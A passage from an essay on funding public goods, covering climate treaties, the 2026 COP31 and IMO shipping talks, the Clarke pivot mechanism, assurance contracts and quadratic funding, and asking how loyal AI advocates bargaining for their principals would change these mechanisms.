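This works only if members are willing to impose the tariff. Unlike a halt to emissions cuts, a tariff mainly hurts the outsider and brings in revenue. But it also raises prices for the members' consumers and invites retaliation, so an outsider with a large economy may doubt that members will impose it.

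The European Union's carbon border charge, which entered its full phase in January 2026, is narrower than Nordhaus's tariff. It makes importers of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other products pay for the emissions from production, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. A steelmaker that sells a tenth of its output to Europe therefore faces the charge on only that tenth. The charge protects European producers from competitors who pay nothing for their emissions, but does less to punish a country for staying out of a treaty. It still gives other governments a reason to set their own carbon price, because they then keep money that would otherwise go to Europe.

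Countries that face such a charge may regard it as protectionism. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that developing countries found the proposed outcome of November's UN climate summit inadequate on several subjects, including the charge's effects. Countries also have to negotiate who may impose penalties, and on what grounds.

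### The talks of late 2026

That summit, COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, ended on 22 November, two days late. *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31* (Paul, 2026) calls it the longest UN climate conference ever. Countries agreed on 36 agenda items, including some on climate finance and adaptation, but disagreements over fossil fuels blocked an overall political deal, according to *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* in Hürriyet Daily News. Chatterjee and Kung, who write for a campaign network critical of rich countries, blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels.

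Free riding does not explain this failure very well. Nearly every country took part in the talks, and any of them could block the text because adoption required consensus. Skilled advocates might have found a trade, perhaps more money for adaptation in return for stronger language on fossil fuels. But the pact was a political declaration, and adopting it would not have removed any country's incentive to leave emissions cuts to others.

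Emissions rules should be easier to enforce in shipping, because countries that enforce international pollution rules can apply them to any ship that enters their ports, whichever flag it flies. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization, the UN body that regulates shipping, approved a draft Net-Zero Framework that would limit emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limits. Much of the money would go to a fund that helps developing countries clean up their shipping. Countries could not easily escape these rules by staying out, so the framework's opponents had a strong reason to stop its adoption.

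In October 2025 delegates voted to put off the decision for a year (Mishra, 2025, *Talks on net zero shipping framework shelved*). The following May the IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) announced a working group to narrow the differences and a provisional session on 4 December, which never took place. The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to put into practice later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

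Countries agreed instead on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the draft framework's two tiers of emissions targets with a single path that splits in two at some unspecified later date. It also lets companies meet their obligations by investing in projects to clean up shipping, possibly at a profit, whereas the framework would have required them to pay into the fund.

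The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) attributes the delay to a handful of countries and says that most countries supported the framework's core design. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the group that blocked the framework in 2025. These governments seem to oppose the rules themselves, unlike a country that wants the rules but would like others to bear the cost. A loyal advocate for an oil exporter would probably oppose the rules too, unless somebody offered enough compensation.

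### What better negotiators would change

In these talks, AI advocates could search through far more combinations of targets, payments and deadlines than a human delegation can, work out how much compensation an opponent would accept, and check whether members were keeping their promises. They could also make it easier for small countries to follow every part of a negotiation. If there is a deal that every government prefers but nobody has found, the advocates would have a good chance of finding it.

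Loyal AI agents would not change a government's incentive to stay out of a treaty. Dixit and Olson's model already assumes perfect bargaining among those who join, and one version of Barrett's also assumes that countries always keep the promises they sign. When a member's costs don't depend on how many others join, assuming perfect compliance makes no difference to how many countries can cooperate. A treaty that can deter its members from leaving can also deter them from cheating, since no form of cheating hurts the others more than leaving does. Barrett writes that full cooperation takes more than "negotiation acumen".

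Better bargaining inside an agreement can reduce the number of parties that join. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* (Wakayama and Yamato, 2023) compares an efficient procedure for funding a public good with one in which each participant chooses how much to give. When parties can stay out, voluntary giving may provide more of the good and leave everyone better off on average, because more parties take part. A party has less reason to join if it expects the others to provide plenty of the good without it.

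Skilled agents could also become better at refusing to negotiate. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, imagine two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, so each gains 8 if they split the cost. If one family refuses to discuss it, the other does best to buy an inferior cable, which costs 25 and is worth 20 to each, and sell its neighbour access for 10. The family that refused then gains 10 and the buyer gains 5, which together is 1 less than if they had shared the good cable. This happens even though the buyer can cut off a neighbour who doesn't pay.

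The example works only if a family can ignore offers indefinitely, which might be easier for a software agent than for a neighbour. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen later found that two parties always reach an efficient outcome in a different model of contract negotiations. When there are more than two parties and participation is voluntary, they can still fail to reach one.

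Compulsion can solve the problem. Dixit and Olson outline a form of coercion that restores efficiency, and the experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues shows that little may be needed. When all players had to take part in negotiations over a lowest common denominator, they often came close to the best possible outcome. If the lowest figure named binds the whole group, a player who names a low figure also lets everyone else pay less. Under that rule, even purely selfish advocates in the thousand-person fund would name the full £1, but only if none of them could opt out. National governments can require their citizens to take part, but no authority can make countries such as the United States or Saudi Arabia do so.

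## Asking every advocate what the public good is worth

A national government can make its citizens pay for a public good, but first it has to find out whether the good is worth its cost. If everyone had an AI advocate, the government could ask millions of advocates in an afternoon what the good is worth to their principals. A loyal advocate would answer honestly only if honesty served its principal, and that depends on what the government does with the answers.

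Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are considering a project that costs £90. It is worth £55 to Ana, £40 to Ben and £10 to Cara, or £105 in total, so it should go ahead. If they pay in proportion to the values their advocates report, honest reports lead to bills of about £47, £34 and £9. Ana's advocate could report £40 instead, which would bring the total to exactly £90 and save her about £7. But Ben's advocate has the same incentive, and if it reports £30 while Ana's reports £40, the total falls to £80 and the project fails.

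Fixed bills of £30 each cause the opposite problem, because they give advocates a reason to exaggerate. Ana's advocate would try to get the project approved by reporting that it was worth £1,000 to her, and Cara's would respond by reporting that it did her £1,000 of harm.

### The pivot mechanism

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or choices into a decision and payments. The economist Edward Clarke discovered one, usually called the pivot or Clarke mechanism, that gives even selfish participants a reason to be honest. In the example, the project goes ahead if the reported values add up to at least £90, and everyone then pays £30. Anyone whose report changes the decision also pays a tax, which Tideman and Tullock's *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* describes as "a special charge equal to the net cost to others".

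| | Value | Value minus £30 share | Net value to the other two | Tax | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £55 | £25 | −£10 | £10 | £15 |
| Ben | £40 | £10 | £5 | 0 | £10 |
| Cara | £10 | −£20 | £35 | 0 | −£20 |

Ben and Cara together lose £10 from the project, so it would not go ahead without Ana. This makes her pivotal, and she pays that £10 as a tax.

Ana's report affects whether the project goes ahead but not what she pays if it does. Ben and Cara value it at £50 between them, so Ana pays the remaining £40 whether her advocate reports £41 or £1,000. A report below £40 would stop the project, and she would miss a gain of £15. If the project were worth only £35 to her, a report of £45 would make her pay £40 for it. Reporting honestly is therefore best for her whatever the other two report, which economists call a dominant strategy, and her advocate doesn't need to know anything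 about them. Cara's advocate could stop the project only by reporting that it would do her more than £5 of harm, and she would then owe a tax of £35 to avoid a loss of £20.

For a yes-or-no project, the pivot mechanism does what Samuelson thought impossible, but Cara loses £20 and would refuse to take part if she could. The group also has £10 left over.

### Why the tax cannot be handed back

If the group divides Ana's £10 tax equally, Ben gains when her tax is higher. If his advocate reports £26 instead of £40, the project still goes ahead, but Ana's tax rises to £24 and Ben's share of it from £3.33 to £8. Cara's advocate has a similar reason to report zero. If both advocates underreport in this way, the reports total £81 and the project fails. Returning the tax to Ana would not work either, because she could then exaggerate the project's value to her for free.

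A better-designed refund cannot solve the problem completely. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that any mechanism that always reaches the efficient decision and makes honesty a dominant strategy belongs to a family that the economist Theodore Groves had proposed. When a project goes ahead, each participant in a Groves mechanism receives the others' net value, minus a charge that depends only on the others' reports. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that the result also holds when people's values are limited to a certain range.

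Two neighbours are enough to show why the books don't balance. Each may gain £10 or lose £10 from a project after paying a share of the cost. Let a and b be the charge to the first neighbour when the second gains or loses, and let c and d be the charge to the second when the first gains or loses. If both gain, each receives £10, so the charges must add up to £20. In every other case the payments cancel out or the project doesn't happen, so the charges must add up to zero:

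a + c = 20 and b + d = 0

b + c = 0 and a + d = 0

The four charges add up to £20 according to the first line and to zero according to the second, so no set of charges works. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) recounts that the same two economists proved the general result in 1979. It also proves that the surplus shrinks towards zero as the group grows, because it becomes unlikely that anyone is pivotal. A large group could give the small surplus to an outsider and lose very little.

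Reporting in turn can also reduce the tax, according to Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2008), *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems*. If Ben's advocate reports last, it can say £50 instead of £40. This costs Ben nothing, and it saves Ana £10 because she is no longer pivotal.

The same freedom makes collusion easy. *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Green and Laffont, 1977) points out that any two people can get what they want by both announcing very large values. Suppose the project is worth only £35 each to Ana and Ben, so it should not go ahead. If their advocates each report £60, it goes ahead and neither is pivotal. Ana and Ben gain £5 each, and Cara loses £20. Advocates that constantly negotiate with one another would be good at finding such deals.

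Green and Laffont suggest asking only a random sample of people, partly because conspirators would have trouble finding one another. In one of their simulations, the best sample size for a population of a million was 238 people.

### When anyone can refuse

The pivot mechanism works only if Cara has to take part. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement. They assumed that each person knows only their own value for the project, that one person's value gives no information about another's, and that the participants must themselves cover a cost that grows in proportion to their number. Under these conditions, the chance that an efficient project goes ahead falls towards zero as the group grows, whatever mechanism the group uses.

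Suppose a public good costs £5 a head and is worth either £0 or £20 to each person, with equal probability. It is worth £10 on average, so a large group should almost always provide it. People who value it at £0 will not agree to pay anything, so those who value it at £20 have to pay about £10 each. But an advocate for someone who values it at £20 can report £0 to avoid paying.

Let d be the amount by which a report of £20 instead of £0 raises the chance of getting the good. An advocate will accept an expected payment of at most £20 × d for an honest report, because beyond that its principal does better by pretending. Half the people have the high value, so the group can collect at most £10 × d per head. If P is the overall chance of getting the good, the group needs £5 × P per head. Therefore

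5P ≤ 10d, or P ≤ 2d.

In a group of 100, d cannot be more than about 8%, which it reaches if the group provides the good whenever at least half the members report £20. But that rule provides the good about half the time, and a P of one half needs a d of 25%. The group therefore has to require more reports of £20, roughly 61 out of 100, so that each report matters more relative to the chance of getting the good. That many people rarely have the high value.

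| People in the group | Chance that the good is worth its cost | Highest chance of getting it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | less than one in a trillion |

Faster or cleverer advocates would not change these figures, which already assume the best possible mechanism and cost-free negotiation.

### Staying out when everyone's value is known

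In Mailath and Postlewaite's model, a single refusal stops the project for everybody, whereas a climate treaty can go ahead without the countries that stay out. Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, apply this second, harsher condition to mechanisms that charge each participant according to how much they value a little more of the good. They write that economists had come to regard the free-rider problem as solved in theory because several mechanisms produced efficient results once everyone had joined.

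In one of their examples, two people join such a mechanism and pay 2 and 3 for five units of a public good. If the person who pays 2 stays out, the other still buys three units, so the person who stays out saves 2 and loses benefits worth only about 1. The person who pays 3 would also do better by staying out, saving 3 and losing benefits worth 2.75. Neither has any private information, so dishonest reports don't cause the failure.

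The problem grows with the size of the group. In a version with ten identical people, a person is better off leaving even if they expect five others to leave. In a group of a thousand, the same is true even if they expect 631 others to leave. But Saijo and Yamato note that people in experiments have cooperated because of spiteful behaviour. A loyal advocate would not hurt its own principal to spite a free rider unless the principal wanted it to.

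### Ways around the theorems

A group that can exclude non-payers avoids both results. In the example with values of £0 and £20, half the people would pay a £10 fee, which would cover the cost exactly, and the rest would lose nothing by being excluded. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman 2002) proves that a fixed fee is close to the best that a large voluntary group can do. Advocates also have no reason to lie about whether their principals would pay it. But exclusion can be wasteful. If the lower value were £4 instead of £0, the £10 fee would still keep half the people out, although letting them in would cost nothing.

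Large groups also do better when the total cost does not rise with their number. *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) describes mechanisms that come close to full efficiency as long as the cost grows more slowly than roughly the square root of the number of participants. Suppose the good costs £500 however many people share it. A group of 100 has at best a 1.6% chance of getting it, as before, but the best chance rises to about 87% for 10,000 people and 99% for a million, who need to raise only a twentieth of a penny each. So free software is a better candidate for voluntary funding than a service whose cost rises with the population. But the calculation assumes that one refusal stops the project. If the others would go ahead anyway, an advocate would still do best to stay out.

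Compulsory participation is the most general way around the problem. The government could charge everyone £5 and provide the good if the average report was above £5. In a large population, almost no single report would change the result, so people would gain nothing by lying, although an honest report would hardly matter either. For smaller groups, Hellwig describes a mechanism that reaches the efficient decision and balances its budget if its designer knows what participants believe about one another. But somebody always has to accept a loss, like the half of the people in the example who would pay £5 for something worthless to them.

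Those people might have agreed to the scheme in advance, because before anyone knows their own value, it offers each person an even chance of gaining £15 or losing £5. A loyal advocate would therefore sign up, but would want to leave once it learned that its principal's value was £0. A group that chooses its rule after people know their values may not choose the efficient one. Hoffmann and Renes had groups of three vote on a decision rule before using it. They observe that people who dislike a project often have a better chance of blocking it under an inefficient rule.

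### Betting on the neighbours

Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem also assumes that one person's value reveals nothing about another's. But someone who hates traffic fumes can probably guess that the neighbours do too. Suppose there are two neighbours, each with a high or low value for cleaner air, and a two-thirds chance that their values match. A mechanism can attach a bet to every low report. The person reporting wins £1 if the other neighbour also reports a low value and loses £2 otherwise. Honest people break even on average, since two-thirds of £1 equals one-third of £2, while someone with a high value who reports a low one loses £1 on average. Raising the stakes increases the penalty for lying, and honest people still break even.

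If the chance of a match were only 51%, the stakes would have to be about £25 each way to produce the same £1 penalty. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) argues that such bets may suit oil companies but not householders who want compensation for pollution. The paper finds that a large group can reach the efficient decision even if residents never have to pay anything. But under the best such scheme in a simple version of the model, residents who suffer from the pollution receive money only if everyone else reports suffering too.

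The bets also depend on a close link between what people want and what they expect others to want. Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, shows that if two people can have the same expectations but different values, free riding returns and the chance of getting the good falls back to zero in large groups. AI advocates might weaken this link. If they all had the same good data about a neighbourhood, they would make the same predictions about it whatever their principals wanted, and the bets could not be used to tell those principals apart.

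### Krier's bargaining club

Krier, who proposed letting AI advocates bargain over street traffic, also has a plan for homeowners who face an ugly new building. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Krier claims that homeowners do best by reporting their true minimum. Overstating it could prevent a deal, and everyone receives the same price, so a homeowner would not get a bigger payment by exaggerating.

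Suppose three households would accept no less than £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000 respectively, and the developer would pay up to £100,000 in total. If all three get the same price, it must be at least £30,000 each, or £90,000 in total. If the household with the highest minimum reports £33,000, the total rises to £99,000 and every household gets £3,000 more. Either of the others could raise the price in the same way. A household that doesn't know the developer's limit risks losing the deal by overstating its minimum, but some overstatement is usually worth that risk, just as a shop with few competitors charges more than its costs.

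A common price can prevent a mutually beneficial deal even when every household reports honestly. A developer willing to pay £75,000 could give each household its minimum and have £15,000 left, but the club would demand £90,000. The club could instead pay each household its reported minimum, but then all three would have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

Krier's claim would be right if the developer needed only two of three plots and paid each seller the minimum the third owner reported. A household that padded its own minimum could then lose the sale but never raise its price. But an ugly building affects everyone who has to look at it, so the club can't leave out its most demanding member. It needs unanimous agreement from people with private values, which is the situation Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem covers.

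Krier expects some homeowners to name absurd prices and suggests charging them a recurring fee, set as a percentage of the price they claim. Friedman, in *Tactics To Reveal Truth*, makes a similar case for a property tax based on the price at which each owner has agreed to sell, because owners then couldn't hold out when their land was needed for a highway. Adding £1 to the claim brings the owner £1 more if a sale follows but raises the fee every year, so honesty is the best strategy only when the annual fee, as a percentage, equals the annual chance of a sale at the honest price. If that chance is 5%, a 1% fee still encourages owners to overstate their price, and a 10% fee encourages them to understate it. In a voluntary club, a homeowner could also avoid the fee by not joining.

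### If advocates could prove what their principals want

AI might remove the need for such schemes by making people's values verifiable. If Ana, Ben and Cara's advocates could prove that the good is worth £55, £40 and £10 to them, the group could charge them £47, £34 and £9 and leave all three better off. Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem would no longer apply, because nobody's value would be private.

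Proof would also put pressure on advocates that kept quiet. In the example with values of £0 and £20, advocates whose principals had no use for the good would prove this to avoid paying. The group could then assume that everyone else valued it at £20 and charge them £10 each. If one refusal would stop the project, these people would pay. But if the project would go ahead anyway, their advocates would decline to join, as in Saijo and Yamato's model.

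It is also hard to say what would prove that an advocate's figure matches what its principal wants. Krier expects an advocate's model of its principal to be sophisticated but "never perfect", and the advocate has an interest in how that model looks to others. Krier suggests protecting privacy with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof could show that an advocate had applied the agreed formula to a stored figure, but not that the figure was accurate. A principal might also change its preferences to get a smaller bill.

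Instead of asking people's advocates, a government could estimate what the good is worth to each person from where they live or how they travel. People would have less opportunity to lie, but some would be billed more than the good was worth to them, so the government would still need the power to make them pay.

A loyal advocate should not volunteer that its principal would pay £55 if that raises the bill. Krier thinks users should have complete privacy and control over the profile their agent builds. Under the pivot mechanism, honest disclosure serves the principal, at least within that one decision, but it could harm them later. Anyone who sees that Ana paid £10 in tax can work out that the project was worth at least £40 to her, and may ask her for more next time.

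People might all gain if every advocate disclosed what the public good is worth to its user, but each person would gain more if their own advocate didn't. The law could require disclosure from everyone, as it already does for income tax. This would fit Krier's scheme, in which an agent serves its user only within limits set by law. But the people with the most to pay could respond by telling their advocates less.

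## Assurance contracts with thousands of signers

In an assurance contract, an organiser names a price and each person decides whether to sign, without having to say what the public good is worth to them. The pledges bind only if enough people sign. Crowdfunding sites often work this way, returning the money if a campaign misses its target. AI advocates could read and sign such contracts in seconds, so collecting thousands of signatures would no longer be a practical obstacle.

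Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives two reasons why people might not help build a dike that must be six feet high to stop a flood. They may expect too few others to help, so that their own work would be wasted, or they may expect enough others to help that they can stay at home and still keep dry. A refund removes the first reason but not the second.

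### Refunds when everyone's value is known

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) showed in *Provision of Public Goods* that refunds can sometimes be enough. Suppose a streetlight costs £100 and is worth £60 to each of two neighbours. Each can offer any amount, and the organiser returns the money if the offers total less than £100. But if both offer nothing, neither gains by changing their offer alone, because neither would pay the full £100.

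But neither neighbour has any reason to offer more than £60, so an offer below £40 can never bring the total to £100. An offer of £40 or more might, and the neighbour who makes it pays nothing if the total falls short. Both therefore offer at least £40, and in the only stable outcomes left, the offers add up to exactly £100.

Bagnoli and Lipman prove a similar result for groups of any size. If everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, the group builds it whenever its total value to them exceeds its cost, and nobody pays more than it is worth to them. The proof assumes that people allow for tiny chances that others will offer more than they intended. Loyal advocates may be better than people at this, but they would still need to know what the light is worth to each person. Bagnoli and Lipman warn that without this knowledge people may offer too little.

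The thousand-person fund grows with every pound, unlike a streetlight, which either exists or doesn't. An assurance contract for the fund therefore needs an artificial threshold, such as returning all the money if fewer than 900 people sign. The organiser must be able to stick to this rule. If 899 people had signed, everyone would gain from the organiser keeping the money anyway, and advocates that expected this would have less reason to sign.

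### A thousand people and a 90% threshold

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) examines contracts for goods that people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Someone who wants poverty to fall is satisfied whoever pays for it, so people can free ride on these goods too. The potential gains are large. Suppose a million people each value a dollar of private spending a thousand times as much as a dollar spent on a shared good. If they all switched their spending to the shared good, each would still get a thousand times more value than from spending privately.

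In one example, each of a thousand people values £1 spent on the shared good as much as 1p spent on themselves, the same return as in the thousand-person fund. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays £1 and everyone receives £9 of benefit. Forethought assumes that any money beyond the first £900 adds no benefit.

| Other people who sign | Your gain if you sign | Your gain if you don't |
|---|---|---|
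| 898 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 899 | £8 | 0 |
| 900 or more | £8 | £9 |

Signing gains £8 in the second row and loses £1 in the third. If everyone signs with the same probability, that probability must make the two options equally good on average:

8 × P(exactly 899 others sign) = P(900 or more others sign).

More generally, let N be the number of people, q the share who must sign and m the value of £1 of shared spending to each person. A successful contract is then worth mqN to everyone, and the condition is

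(mqN − 1) × P(exactly qN − 1 others sign) = P(qN or more others sign).

In the example, each person has about an 89.5% chance of signing. For any one person, the chance that exactly 899 of the other 999 sign is 3.7%, and the chance that at least 900 do is about 30%. When all thousand people are counted, the contract succeeds about 33% of the time.

In a better equilibrium, exactly 900 people sign because each knows the contract would fail without them. But as with the ten towns and their flood barrier, somebody has to decide which 100 people don't sign.

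### Why not require everyone to sign?

A lower threshold makes free riding more tempting, because each signature is less likely to matter. These are the results of the same calculation for other thresholds:

| Signatures needed | Chance that each person signs | Chance of success | Chance of success if each person has a 1% chance of not responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
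| 900 | 89.5% | 33% | 33% |
| 990 | 99.2% | 86% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.004% |

If the contract needs all thousand signatures, nobody can get the good without signing, so there is no free riding. But a single missing signature stops the project. Forethought calls such a contract brittle, since one person might refuse irrationally or the organiser might misjudge what someone wants. AI advocates should miss fewer messages than people do, but they would not help if one of the thousand people had no use for the good.

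The problem is worse in very large groups. Forethought also considers 100 million people, again with a 90% threshold. If each person values a dollar of shared spending at 0.1% of a dollar of private spending, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at 0.001%, Forethought puts the chance of success at 0.001%, even though success would give each signer $900 of benefit for $1. Solving the essay's equation gives a chance of about 0.1%, so the contract would still almost certainly fail.

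The chance of success depends on how the gain compares with the random variation in the number of signatures, which grows with the square root of the population. The good must be worth about $12 per dollar pledged for a group of a thousand to have an even chance of success at a 90% threshold, and about $3,760 for a group of 100 million. Larger populations can still do better, because more signers also buy more of the good. At the 0.001% valuation, a contract among 1.7 billion people would succeed about half the time.

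### Paying signers if the contract fails

Tabarrok proposed that the organiser should pay the signers if too few people sign. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) illustrates this with a good that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people, who would pay $80 each. If the organiser promises each signer $5 if anyone refuses, a signer gains $20 when the other nine sign and $5 when any of them refuses. Someone who refuses gets nothing either way. Signing is therefore the best choice whatever the others do, which is why Tabarrok calls this a dominant assurance contract. If everyone signs, the organiser pays no bonus.

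This works only if the contract requires every signature. If nine of ten were enough, exactly nine people would sign in Tabarrok's model, and the tenth would get the good for free.

The contract also does worse when the organiser doesn't know what the good is worth to each person. In one version of the model, the good's value to each person is equally likely to be anything between £0 and £100, and the good costs nothing to produce. To make the most profit, the organiser would ask for signatures from about half the group, and the contract would succeed only half the time. The bonus would have to be about as large as the price.

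Tabarrok's formula implies that the organiser's profit in this case grows only with the square root of the group's size, although he writes that it grows in proportion to the size. With 100 people, the expected profit is about £200 on a good worth £5,000 to the group on average. With 10,000 people, it is about £2,000 on a good worth £500,000. The share of the good's value available to cover costs therefore falls from 4% to 0.4%.

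*scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a LessWrong post, also expresses doubt that these contracts can raise much money when it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. It suggests that advanced AI might identify them more easily by predicting what agents want and reading the code of open-source agents.

A small bonus can make success much more likely, even though, as Forethought objects, it pays out only when the good is not provided and people free ride in the hope that it will be. In the 100-million-person example with $900 of benefit, a bonus of 20 cents would raise the chance of success from about 0.1% to 25%. The bonuses would cost the organiser $14 million on average, which somebody would have to provide. This is a better use of the money than spending it directly on the good, because the contract would give each person an average of $220 of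 benefit, compared with about $136 from direct spending.

### Laboratory tests of bonuses

Cason and Zubrickas ran the first experiment on refund bonuses, and people responded broadly as theory predicts. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, later tested the bonuses on students in groups of ten. Each student privately learned what a project was worth to them, between 20 and 100 experimental dollars. The group had two minutes to pledge a total of 300 and could watch the total rise. Every project was worth at least 469 to its group, so the group lost value whenever a project went unfunded.

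| Bonus if the campaign failed | Campaigns funded | Average shortfall in failed campaigns | Average bonus cost per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 | 0 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| 20% of pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 | 13 |

Both bonuses clearly helped, but the difference in success between them could be due to chance. The early bonus was cheaper and could pay for itself. If the project cost the organiser 273 and the target was 300, the organiser would earn an average of 16.4 per campaign with the early bonus and 15.4 with no bonus. When the bonus applied throughout, pledges came in more slowly and some groups ran out of time.

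Without bonuses, students who saw few early pledges were less likely to contribute later. Cason and colleagues attribute this to conditional cooperation, because in their theory the timing of refundable pledges should not affect success. The results may not carry over to loyal advocates, or to groups of millions, where a single pledge almost never matters.

Bonuses might also help advocates to choose between campaigns, because an organiser with a bad project is more likely to fail and have to pay them. In a later experiment, reported in *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024), entrepreneurs offered bonuses over twice as often for good projects as for bad ones. Investors backed projects with bonuses at more than three times the rate of those without.

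### Changing one's preferences to avoid paying

Forethought's deeper objection applies even if advocates never make mistakes. If everyone's preferences were known, an organiser could invite only people who would gain from the contract, require every one of them to sign, and expect them all to do so. But this gives people a reason to avoid being invited. Someone who expected such a contract could change their own preferences so that they no longer cared about the good. The organiser would then leave them out, and others would pay for something this person had originally wanted. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to sign the contract.

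If the organiser could check who had ever cared about the good, it could promise in advance to include all of them in the contract. People would then gain nothing by changing their preferences, because they would afterwards refuse to sign and the contract would fail. But they could try to change them before the organiser made the promise. Forethought describes the result as a race to commit first and suspects that the problem may have no solution.

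This seems less of a threat for people as they are now. Few of us can stop caring about poverty at will, and someone who did would also stop helping in other ways. But AI advocates offer an easier method. A principal could instruct their advocate to refuse all such contracts and let organisers verify the instruction. Organisers would then have the same reason to leave the principal out, even though the principal still cared about the good.

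### The case for taxation

Forethought concludes that taxation is currently the best approach, partly because Saijo and Yamato proved that some kinds of voluntary mechanism cannot guarantee full participation. It favours distributing power widely, so that more people can gain from shared goods, while keeping a government that can collect taxes. It accepts that taxes make some people pay for things they don't value and that a majority may ignore goods that only a minority wants. It also sees promise in cooperation between agents that reason alike, which would need no contract.

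Voting for a tax is safer than giving voluntarily, because the voter pays only if everyone else does. In the thousand-person fund, even an advocate for a selfish principal would therefore vote to charge everyone £1.

Whether contracts or taxes would increase spending on moral goods depends on what people want. Forethought notes that many people now seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good each pound does. If that continued, making shared goods cheaper in these ways would not lead people to spend a larger share of their income on them.

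### Paying in instalments

Forethought spent less time on mechanisms with several rounds but thinks one might work. Everyone in the thousand-person fund could pay 50p in the first round, 25p in the second, 12.5p in the third and so on, with all payments ending if anyone missed one. Skipping the first payment would save a person about 50p but lose them a £4.50 gain from later rounds. Every later round offers the same trade-off on a smaller scale, so a loyal advocate would keep paying.

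Bagnoli and Lipman describe a similar scheme. It can't have a known last round, because nobody would pay in that round, so nobody would have a reason to pay in the one before, and so on back to the first. It also breaks as easily as a unanimous contract, since one failed payment stops the other 999 people from giving.

Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, find that people who contribute in instalments can essentially complete a project even when they see only the total raised. This requires many rounds, participants with similar preferences, and either patience or very short rounds. AI agents could easily pay every second. But Marx and Matthews show only that such equilibria exist, not that people would reach them. In the model in *Noncooperative Dynamic Contribution to a Public Project*, however, groups that don't cooperate abandon large projects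 that would be worth completing and finish others too slowly.

Rounds can also help when a group wants several units of a good. In an example from Bagnoli and Lipman, taking their figures as hundreds of pounds, the first of two streetlights costs £100 and is worth £100 to each of two neighbours. The second costs £130 and is worth £70 to each. If they raise the whole £230 at once, at least one neighbour pays more than £100. That neighbour could pay £100 less and lose only the second light, worth £70. Raising the money for one light at a time solves this, because anyone who pays too little for the second light loses it and saves only what they would have paid for it.

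### Smaller groups

Another answer to brittleness is to divide people into smaller groups. In the thousand-person fund, 200 people paying £1 each give everyone a benefit worth £2, so an organiser could offer five separate contracts, each requiring the signatures of 200 named people. Every advocate would have a reason to sign, because its principal would pay £1 and gain £2 if the rest of the group signed too. If each person had a one in a thousand chance of failing to respond, each contract would succeed 82% of the time, compared with 37% for a single contract requiring all thousand signatures.

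The groups can't be too small, though, because in this example signing is only worthwhile if they have more than 100 members. At the 0.001% valuation they would need more than 100,000, and even very reliable advocates might not produce that many signatures without a single failure. Some might also refuse in the hope that the organiser would find someone else to replace them.

People may also prefer smaller groups because they care more about goods that benefit their own group. Forethought imagines a world of 10 billion people in which a billion share a nationality and value a national good 100 times as much as one for all humanity. Those billion people would gain ten times as much by pooling their money with one another as with everyone. Smaller groups could therefore make cooperation easier but direct money towards goods that fewer people want.

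### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding encourages people to give by adding matching money to their gifts. If n people give amounts c₁ to cₙ, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

One person giving £4 brings the project £4, but four people giving £1 each bring it £16, because the scheme adds more matching money when more people give. One donor could exploit this by splitting £1 into 1p gifts from a hundred false identities, which would bring in £100. The scheme therefore needs a way to stop AI agents from giving under invented names.

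In the thousand-person fund, gifts of just 0.1p each would bring in the full £1,000. If one person then gave slightly more, the fund would grow by about a thousand times the extra amount and the giver would get back ten times that amount, so even a selfish principal's advocate would contribute.

But the donors would have supplied only £1 of the £1,000. Forethought points out that the matching money has to come from outside the scheme, and that it is unclear who would provide it without taxes. If the same thousand people had to supply the other £999, each would owe 99.9p, and a loyal advocate would refuse to pay unless the law required it.

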